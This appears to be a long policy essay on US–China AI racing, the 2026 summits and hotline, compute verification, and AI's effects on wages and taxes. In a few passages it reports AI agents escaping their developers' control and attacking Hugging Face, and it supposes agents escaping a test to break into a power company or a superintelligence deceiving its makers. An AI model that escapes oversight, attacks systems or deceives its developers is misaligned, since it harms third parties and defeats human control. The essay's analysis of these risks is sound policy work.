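In the RAND model, B is higher for a state that is better able to survive coming second. If B rises from 20 to 60 for both states, the benefit of better odds falls from 16 to 8, which is less than c = 10, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. But if only the United States becomes more resilient, China still has the same reason to race, and the United States will race in response. The United States still gains from preparing, because it can expect 70 from a race instead of 50. This supports Frelinger and Mueller's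 view that the strategy is worthwhile whatever course the race takes, but it also gives Washington a reason to want China to feel secure.

Resilience can encourage racing too. Better hospitals and safer software would reduce the harm from an AI accident, and so lower c. If B rises to 60 but c falls from 10 to 5, both states will race again. Each could then expect 75, which is still more than in the original example. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, counts resilience as a competitive advantage. He compares AI competition to a marathon in which a country's position depends on the benefits it accumulates, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles accidents well can therefore finish ahead without the most advanced models.

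Resilience is also expensive. Mueller notes that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Spreading an AI project over many sites makes it harder to destroy but may slow it down, and leaders who believe the race is winner-takes-all would be least willing to accept the delay.

### What could change governments' choices

Governments act on their beliefs about these quantities, which no one has measured. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants played out an American response to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Such exercises can't show what real leaders would do, but they suggest that a belief about A − B can change policy before anyone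 knows whether the belief is true.

Evidence about how long a lead lasts would therefore be useful. If rivals repeatedly matched the best models within months, and their armies and factories benefited almost as much, coming first would seem only slightly better than coming second. China might even prefer to follow closely and copy what works. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If so, the model's assumption that both states value winning equally is wrong, and Washington may be racing to win something that Beijing values less. A sudden leap in abilities would suggest that coming first matters more, especially if it helped one state find the other's submarines.

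Mazarr doesn't expect such a leap, because superintelligence would emerge in many steps and reach some fields long before others. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that less certain. But a country would still have to build factories and test weapons before better models gave it much military power.

Governments could also find out how much caution lowers their chance of winning. The RAND example assumes that a cautious state's chance falls from 50% to 30%, which would be a large drop for a short delay. Lifland estimates that a wait like Anthropic's would delay full automation of AI research by only about two weeks. If a measure like that left the cautious state with a 45% chance, the benefit of racing would fall to 4, and mutual caution would be stable with c = 10. This result holds only if the measure prevents a harm of 10, and a very short wait may prevent much less.

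Evidence of danger raises c, but it can prevent a race only if it persuades both sides. Suppose Washington believes c is 25 and Beijing believes it is 10. Beijing will race, and Washington, knowing this, will race too, even though by its own estimate it will get 35 instead of 60. A secret American intelligence report would not help unless Beijing believed it. An accident or a test that Chinese scientists could study and repeat might help, particularly if it showed that a developer had lost control of its own model. The July attack by OpenAI's agents could have this effect, since it happened inside a leading company and showed that being ahead did not protect its developers from losing control.

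Better safety research can lead states to race when they would otherwise hold back. If researchers reduced c from 25 to 10, two states already racing would each gain, going from 35 to 50. But two states that had been holding back would now be tempted to race, and could each fall from 60 to 50. The states could avoid this loss if new safeguards came with a way to detect and punish racing, or if the safeguards took so little time that a careful developer was no slower than a reckless one.

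## What international agreements can do

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI model may become or how fast a country may develop one. The Council of Europe opened a legally binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but the treaty covers human rights and democracy and excludes national defence. Governments have also set up summits, expert panels and a hotline, which help them understand one another but can't make any country slow down.

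### Summits, panels and proposals

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do serious harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves, with no penalty for breaking the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, and no summit body could judge whether it was still keeping its Seoul promise. By then the summits had moved away from safety. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the final statement in Paris in 2025, and India chose "impact" as the theme for 2026.

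The International AI Safety Report also grew out of the Bletchley meeting. Its scientists summarise the evidence but recommend no policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support the report. The scientists can't require companies to give them data.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a similar body, a scientific panel of 40 experts, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports may not tell governments what to do. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the UN generally can't override governments on technology, and that its search for consensus risks weakening any agreement. Expert panels can still help lead to treaties. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and countries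 signed a climate convention two years later, though it set no binding limits on emissions.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. China emphasises helping poorer countries obtain and use AI. This is likely to appeal to them because, according to Chatham House, many care more about access to chips and data than about writing their own rules. But an organisation that spreads AI may do little to restrain it, and China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

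### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a "communication channel for SI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same arrangements but calls the technology AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement gave few details and that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

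The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt warning could persuade it otherwise. But neither government has said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

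Governments also can't share information they don't have. American companies have no general federal duty to report AI incidents, so the US government might learn of an AI's escape after the Chinese government did. And either government can refuse to answer a hotline call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

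Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but didn't describe them. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, and the commitment might be met even if an officer approved every AI recommendation within seconds.

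At the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by calling for coordination as long as nobody proposes inspections.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to slow or stop AI development would need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors could begin with chips, because few factories can make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check at random that chips were where their owners said. They would also need access to China's chip factories and would have to find the chips that companies had already bought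 or smuggled.

Large data centres can also be detected. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, completing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough to supply more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot data centres of that size, along with their cooling systems and power lines, and electricity and customs records can help confirm what the buildings are.

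Nobody can tell from outside, though, whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on, a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them. The company would keep records of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check the records against the fingerprints.

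They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a secret run uses a share f of the registered chips and inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one from that run is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a training run uses 1% of registered chips, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding it. This calculation doesn't cover unregistered chips.

AI-run research is the hardest to verify. Recursive self-improvement might consist of thousands of small experiments, each far below any limit, run on computers that also serve customers. Inspectors would have to read logs and talk to staff, as embedded evaluators do, but on behalf of a foreign government. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence even though it had invited METR. Chatham House thinks China can't accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

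Fingerprints would address part of that objection. Another idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose "managed access" rules allow a state facing a surprise inspection to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. That works better in a chemical plant, where inspectors can take samples, than in an AI laboratory, where most of the evidence is on the computers. No state has ever requested such an inspection.

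### How better algorithms erode a limit

Even a well-policed limit on computing power gets weaker with time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given performance threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today becomes steadily easier to hide:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips, for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
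| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 14 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 0.5 megawatts |

Suppose inspectors can reliably find any unregistered site that draws at least 5 megawatts. The time until a cheat could train the same model unseen is:

t = ln(40 ÷ 5) ÷ ln 3

This comes to just under two years. More efficient chips would shorten it.

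States could cut the computing limit by two-thirds every year, but after four years it would apply to clusters of a few hundred chips, which many universities and ordinary companies own. States could also restrict research on algorithms, but that would mean policing what scientists publish and discuss. The problem may be smaller than the table suggests, because an agreement that stopped very large training runs might also slow the discovery of ways to train with less computing. If it doesn't, a computing limit mainly gains states a few years.

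### The case for prohibition

Some advocates want governments to ban the building of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

ControlAI's staff criticised Amodei's June plan to test models and block dangerous releases, because it would still let companies develop dangerous models. A superintelligence that could escape or deceive its makers would be dangerous before release, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. ControlAI also objected to democracies working together to stay ahead in AI. The leading countries would still cut corners to keep their lead, and those behind would have a reason to attack before that lead became decisive. The group therefore wants worldwide restrictions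 on development.

Amodei's November proposal addresses part of the criticism, because it would let a government block the training and internal use of AI models as well as their release. But it would apply to American companies first, and would let them continue towards superintelligence as long as safety kept pace with their progress.

Many people would support a ban that could later be lifted. A public statement in October 2025, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban need not cover today's chatbots or a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. But it would have to forbid something that inspectors can recognise before anyone builds superintelligence, because detecting it afterwards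 would be too late. In practice that probably means banning very large training runs and automated AI research, both of which are hard to check.

### Replies to the case for prohibition

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He believes they can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He and MIRI's researchers therefore disagree about whether careful work with current methods can make AI safe. If it can't, nearly all of his other reasons for continuing no longer hold.

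Delaying superintelligence would also delay its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, which is a generous assumption, a one-year delay would result in 30 million additional deaths, or about 0.37% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. A ten-year ban would have to cut the risk by about 3.7 points. People who put the risk at 20% may find that reduction plausible, but it is impossible if the risk is already below 1%.

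Others doubt that states would ever agree. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that lasting governance may come only in response to a crisis. Miotti fears that a crisis involving superintelligence would leave nobody time to respond. If both are right, the best hope would be a survivable accident that was serious enough to change minds. Nobody can count on that, but diplomats could have a draft treaty ready in case it happens.

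The most serious objection is that a ban would restrain cautious states while the least cautious one kept developing AI. Supporters of a ban answer that other states could cut off the chips it would still need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, went further in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That might stop a small country but could start a war with a nuclear power. A ban would therefore have to include both the United States and China from the start, while smaller states could join later or face a chip embargo.

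### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China down by restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, so TSMC can't avoid them by selling from Taiwan. Washington has not been consistent. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions again, according to BigGo Finance.

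Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Controls may make it easier to slow down because they preserve a lead. If American companies are six months ahead, they can pause for up to six months before a Chinese rival that keeps working at the same speed catches up, or for up to a year if controls extend the lead to a year. Controls also give the United States something to offer in a negotiation.

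But a lead of months is far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks necessary, so China would have to slow down too, and export controls may make it less willing to. Each side already suspects the other's motives. Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media saw Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help America, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If Americans ask for a joint slowdown while withholding chips, Chinese officials have some reason to think the Americans want China to stay behind.

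Export controls also push China to make more of its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will lose its hold over the supply, and inspectors under any later agreement will have more factories to check. Smuggling also makes inspection harder, because traders who hide chips from American customs officers hide them from treaty inspectors too.

The Shenzhen meeting offers weak evidence on how much controls damage trust. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips remained unresolved, and analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) said the new curbs could strain relations. Yet the leaders met warmly and kept talking about AI, so controls have not prevented promises that require little of either side. Neither government has offered an agreement that would require real sacrifices, so it is unknown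 whether controls would prevent one.

The two approaches could be combined if the United States sold chips only to data centres that admitted inspectors. American legislators have proposed requiring exported chips to be able to confirm their location, which would help to detect smuggling and might later help to verify a treaty. China would have to trust that the chips did nothing else. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design the verification device together.

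### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

Nuclear explosions are much easier to detect than training runs. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, but most of its 321 planned monitoring stations are already running. They detect vibrations and sample the air, and they picked up all six of North Korea's tests. Secret work before a test is harder to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s, but learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had a large secret weapons programme. AI inspectors would face a similar problem with unregistered chips. They would also have to worry about copying, because anyone who steals a model's weights can duplicate them in minutes, which no state can do with the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

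The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, negotiated by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, greatly reduced fallout even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. With superintelligence, a single country outside an agreement might be enough to cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The small number of leading developers seems to make AI easier to control, but more countries become able to build a given model as better algorithms make it three times cheaper each year. The cost of enriching uranium has not fallen that fast.

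Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear tests, which can be banned with almost no loss to civilians because hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a nuclear explosion. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and keep the right to civilian reactors. This works partly because inspectors can measure the difference between the two uses. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while a weapon usually needs about 90%. With AI, the same chips and often the same model can be used to treat patients, write software and help build a successor, and no measurement yet separates a safe model from a dangerous one as clearly.

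## Wages, taxes and welfare when machines do the work

Even if safety tests and treaties stop AI from causing disasters, AI that does exactly what its owners want could leave many people without enough to live on, because most households depend on wages. Governments also rely on wages for revenue, and usually tax them more heavily than profits.

### How automation changes wages

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Suppose an accounting firm spends ten hours on each client's tax return, and software takes over six of them. If the number of clients stayed the same, the firm would need 60% fewer hours of work. But cheaper returns attract more clients, and with two and a half times as many, the firm would need as many hours as before. The software may also create a new task, such as an hour spent checking its results. Each return would then take five hours, and the number of clients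 would only have to double to keep total hours the same.

Over the past two centuries, higher output and new tasks have more than made up for the tasks that workers lost to machines, and wages have risen a great deal. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that this might not continue, because new jobs mostly combine old mental steps in new ways. Someone who writes prompts for a chatbot decides what they want, drafts a request, reads the answer and judges it, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If AI could already do every step, it could do the new job from the first day.

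### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest, just as extra cooks don't help a restaurant that has no waiters. In their model, automation raises wages at first, because machines make the automated tasks plentiful and the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

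Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce as long as:

Φ < K ÷ (K + L)

Beyond that point, machines can do so many tasks that there isn't enough capital to do them all. Some people then have to do the same work as machines, and competition pushes everyone's wage down to what it costs to use a machine instead. In one of the paper's examples, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that the rise will continue.

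More capital moves the danger point further away, so the outcome depends on whether automation or investment proceeds faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
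| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay at 0.5 in the model's units. The paper's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.40, so workers end up earning 64% less. They would earn the same 0.5 in this model if they had no machines to work with.

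If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on the speed of automation. Under the paper's figures, wages keep pace with output in the long run as long as machines take over no more than 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, shrinks towards zero. The paper states that this share approaches one, which contradicts its own growth rates. Above 18%, wages collapse.

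The model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household gets richer, because its income from capital grows much faster than its wages fall. A real family that rents its home and owns no shares would get poorer.

### Why labour's share could vanish even if wages don't

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about the labour share. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that AI will be able to do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit.

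He divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. It can grow without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If all work is a bottleneck, output settles at:

Y = A × (Q + H)

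A worker earns what the computing power needed to replace them would produce. Adding computers raises output but not that wage, so labour's share of income falls. The share is H ÷ (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker. Labour receives half of income when Q equals H, and 1% when Q is 99 times H.

Even after somebody invents AGI, a shortage of computers could protect wages for some years. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers took 10^17 operations a second, replacing them all would take 3.6 × 10^26. Computing power would reach that level in about 14 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse gave for running AI models. It would take about nine years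 if better algorithms could replace a worker with a hundredth of that computing power.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The apparent conflict with Korinek and Suh comes from the papers' different starting points. Restrepo's workers start with only their skills, while Korinek and Suh's start with a lot of capital to work with, which raises their wage from 0.5 to 1.40. They lose that advantage when the capital's owners can earn more by using it without them. A zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for land, buildings and electricity. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to make more of them available.

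His average also hides individual losses. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If algorithms are the constraint and computing power is plentiful, a new method can make a skill worthless almost overnight. People whose work AI can't yet do would earn a large premium until AI could do that work too.

### Reasons for doubt

A few tasks that resist automation could keep wages high for a long time. In May, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that if AI did 90% of a job, people could spend all their time on the other 10% and get perhaps ten times as much done. That would protect jobs only if customers wanted much more of the product, as they might with software or medical advice. A month later, Amodei wrote that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

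People may also prefer that humans provide some services. If customers always spent 40% of their income on work that only humans could do, the labour share could hardly fall below 40%, however good AI became. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. But wages in such jobs can keep rising only if customers would refuse a machine however cheap it was. Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

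Slow adoption, which Kapoor and colleagues expect, might prevent a collapse in wages if some tasks always remain for humans. In Korinek and Suh's model, a delay gives investment time to catch up with automation, which can keep wages growing. If machines eventually do every task, the delay only postpones the collapse.

### What the share of income shows

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Their pay hasn't necessarily fallen. If national income grows by 5% and pay by 4%, a 50% share drops to 49.5%, even though everyone may be better off.

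Another official measure of the labor share covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that it had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Most of the decline therefore happened before ChatGPT existed. Economists have blamed trade with China, the growth of very profitable large companies and weaker unions, among other things. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, emphasises that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years.

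AI may still have contributed to the recent fall in workers' share of national income, and it can lower that share without replacing anyone. When companies buy huge numbers of chips, the chipmakers' profits rise faster than their payrolls, so a smaller share of national income goes to workers.

Productivity growth shows little sign of a transformation. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. That is close to the post-war average and much nearer to Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario than to the 18% growth in their AGI scenarios. Productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as firms laying off their least productive staff. AI's early effects can also fail to show up in productivity figures, because companies spend time reorganising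 before they produce more.

### Who is losing work

The most discussed evidence comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used them to compare people in occupations that AI could affect a lot with people of the same age in less exposed ones. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because they dismissed more.

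The pattern fits what AI is good at. Employment fell among young people in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced people in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Employment also fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The gap remained when the economists left out technology firms and allowed for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they allowed for education, and it is larger in this payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before AI was in wide use, and the economists do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

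Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment figures and didn't find it. They studied the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was in wide use. Unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it hadn't risen relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

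Both results could be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a waiter, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise, though she may earn less for years. Household surveys also have far smaller samples than payroll records, so they can miss a moderate change.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to track benefit claims by occupation. Hyman told TechInformed that there was no evidence of large-scale layoffs due to AI, but that patterns had appeared in the Bay Area, in technology-heavy sectors and among exposed workers with degrees. Claims from occupations highly exposed to AI fell modestly in October, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. But people who have never had a job generally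 can't claim, so this tracker would miss much of what Brynjolfsson's team found.

Evidence from other countries suggests that young workers can lose ground without mass layoffs. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied job advertisements and employment records in 41 countries. When a multinational adopted AI, the share of junior staff at its foreign branches fell, mainly because the branches took on more senior staff. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that terminations had fallen too. Total employment was not clearly different at firms that used AI heavily.

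The job market can also be weak for reasons that affect all workers. The US economy added almost no net jobs in 2025, but the labour force hardly grew either, as Barr (2026) noted in February. When employers hire few people for any reason, newcomers suffer most. Fortune reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had seen no significant effect from AI on American employment as of July, even though the company's chief executive warns of large job losses. On present evidence, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it hasn't yet measurably reduced the total number of jobs.

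### Why governments could lose revenue

Suppose a country has an income of 100 and taxes labour at 30% and capital at 15%. If workers receive 60% of income, the government collects 18 from labour and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. If their share falls to 30%, it collects 9 from labour and 10.5 from capital, or 19.5 in total. Income must then grow by about 23% for the government to collect 24 again, which takes more than ten years at 2% annual growth but only 15 months at 18%. A shift from wages to profits is therefore dangerous for public finances mainly if growth is slow.

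Income must grow even more if the government also supports workers whose wages fall. When total income is 123, workers receive 37, compared with 60 before. If the government replaces half of that loss, total income must rise about 57% above its original level to cover this and other spending. Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that capital income is easy to tax. In practice, shareholders often owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and companies can report profits in countries with low taxes.

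The government could also keep revenue at 24 without any growth by raising the tax on capital from 15% to 21.4%, which is not an extreme rate. But if higher taxes discouraged investment, they could slow the build-up of capital that supports wages in Korinek and Suh's model. The tax would do least harm if it fell on profits far above the return investors need to invest.

Countries without their own AI companies face a worse version of the problem. Call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines. If their foreign customers switched to AI from an American company, the Philippines would lose the wages and the tax on them, while the new profits would be made in the United States. American voters could at least try to tax those profits. Only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection, according to the International Labour Organization,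 so many of those who lost their jobs would receive nothing.

Such countries can still tax purchases of foreign AI through a value-added tax, as many already do with other digital services. Taxing the foreign companies' revenue directly is riskier. In June 2025 Canada dropped a digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Cheap AI would also bring poorer countries benefits such as medical advice where doctors are scarce. But a government can't pay pensions with those benefits unless they also raise incomes that it can tax.

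### One company's plan

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for how the US government could respond to three levels of unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, the government would prepare by offering capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that keep their workers. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits, help people who had used them up, and regulate how quickly firms could replace staff. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would need new taxes and perhaps a basic income. Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies for the highest level.

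Setting responses in advance is sensible when forecasts differ so widely, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) recommends policies that can adapt as evidence comes in. But the unemployment rate is a weak trigger. If 5 people out of a labour force of 100 are unemployed, and 5 more lose their jobs and stop looking, the rate rises only to 5.3%. In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, wages can collapse while everybody still has a job, so the rate wouldn't rise at all. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income. It would be safer to let any of these trigger help.

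Anthropic has an interest in the debate because taxes on AI and limits on replacing workers could reduce its sales. Even so, it accepts in its framework that AI companies may have to pay more tax and that governments may have to slow the replacement of workers. It also committed $200 million, about one day's revenue at its third-quarter rate, though Fortune found few details of how the company would spend the money.

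Brookings, an American think tank, instead sorts the options into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or wider ownership of AI's wealth. Under its scheme, governments need not wait for high unemployment before using brakes. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can greatly benefit workers, but that the country gives up a growing share of its potential output.

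### Help for people who lose work

Unemployment insurance supports spending in a recession, and Anthropic cites evidence that longer benefits during the 2008 crisis and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. In the United States, a 1970 federal law extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but the extension often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency help. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and John Coglianese, who are independent economists, have proposed triggers that would extend benefits automatically.

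Unemployment insurance is poorly suited to unemployment caused by AI. It does little for young people who can't find a first job, because they haven't earned enough to qualify. It also ties benefits to past wages, which makes less sense once people have been out of work for years. Anthropic suggests gradually moving long-term benefits towards the same basic amount for everyone.

Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays less than their old one. Someone who earned $60,000 and now earns $45,000 might receive half of the difference, $7,500 a year, for two years. An American study found that the insurance got people back to work sooner, and that lower unemployment payments and higher tax receipts covered its cost. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The insurance can't help people who can't find a new job, and the payments end even if wages stay low permanently.

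Retention credits pay firms to keep workers and move them to new roles. But firms also claim for people they would have kept anyway. If a credit costs $5,000 per worker and nine out of ten would have stayed without it, the government pays $50,000 for each job it saves. Credits can also keep unproductive firms in business. A similar pandemic scheme attracted so much fraud that the US tax agency stopped processing new claims in 2023.

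Retraining has a modest record. Anthropic reviewed 56 randomised American studies and found that the offer of a training place raised earnings by roughly $1,000 a year and cost about $13,000. The extra earnings would take 13 years to match the cost, and AI might make the new skill obsolete before then. Shorter courses that train people for specific employers have done better. In proposals that Anthropic collected, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, suggests changing the tax code instead. American firms can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face limits on deducting training, and she would treat the two alike.

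### Sharing the income from capital

If labour's share kept falling, people would need income that didn't come from work. Governments could tax AI and pay out the money, or give people a share of what AI earns.

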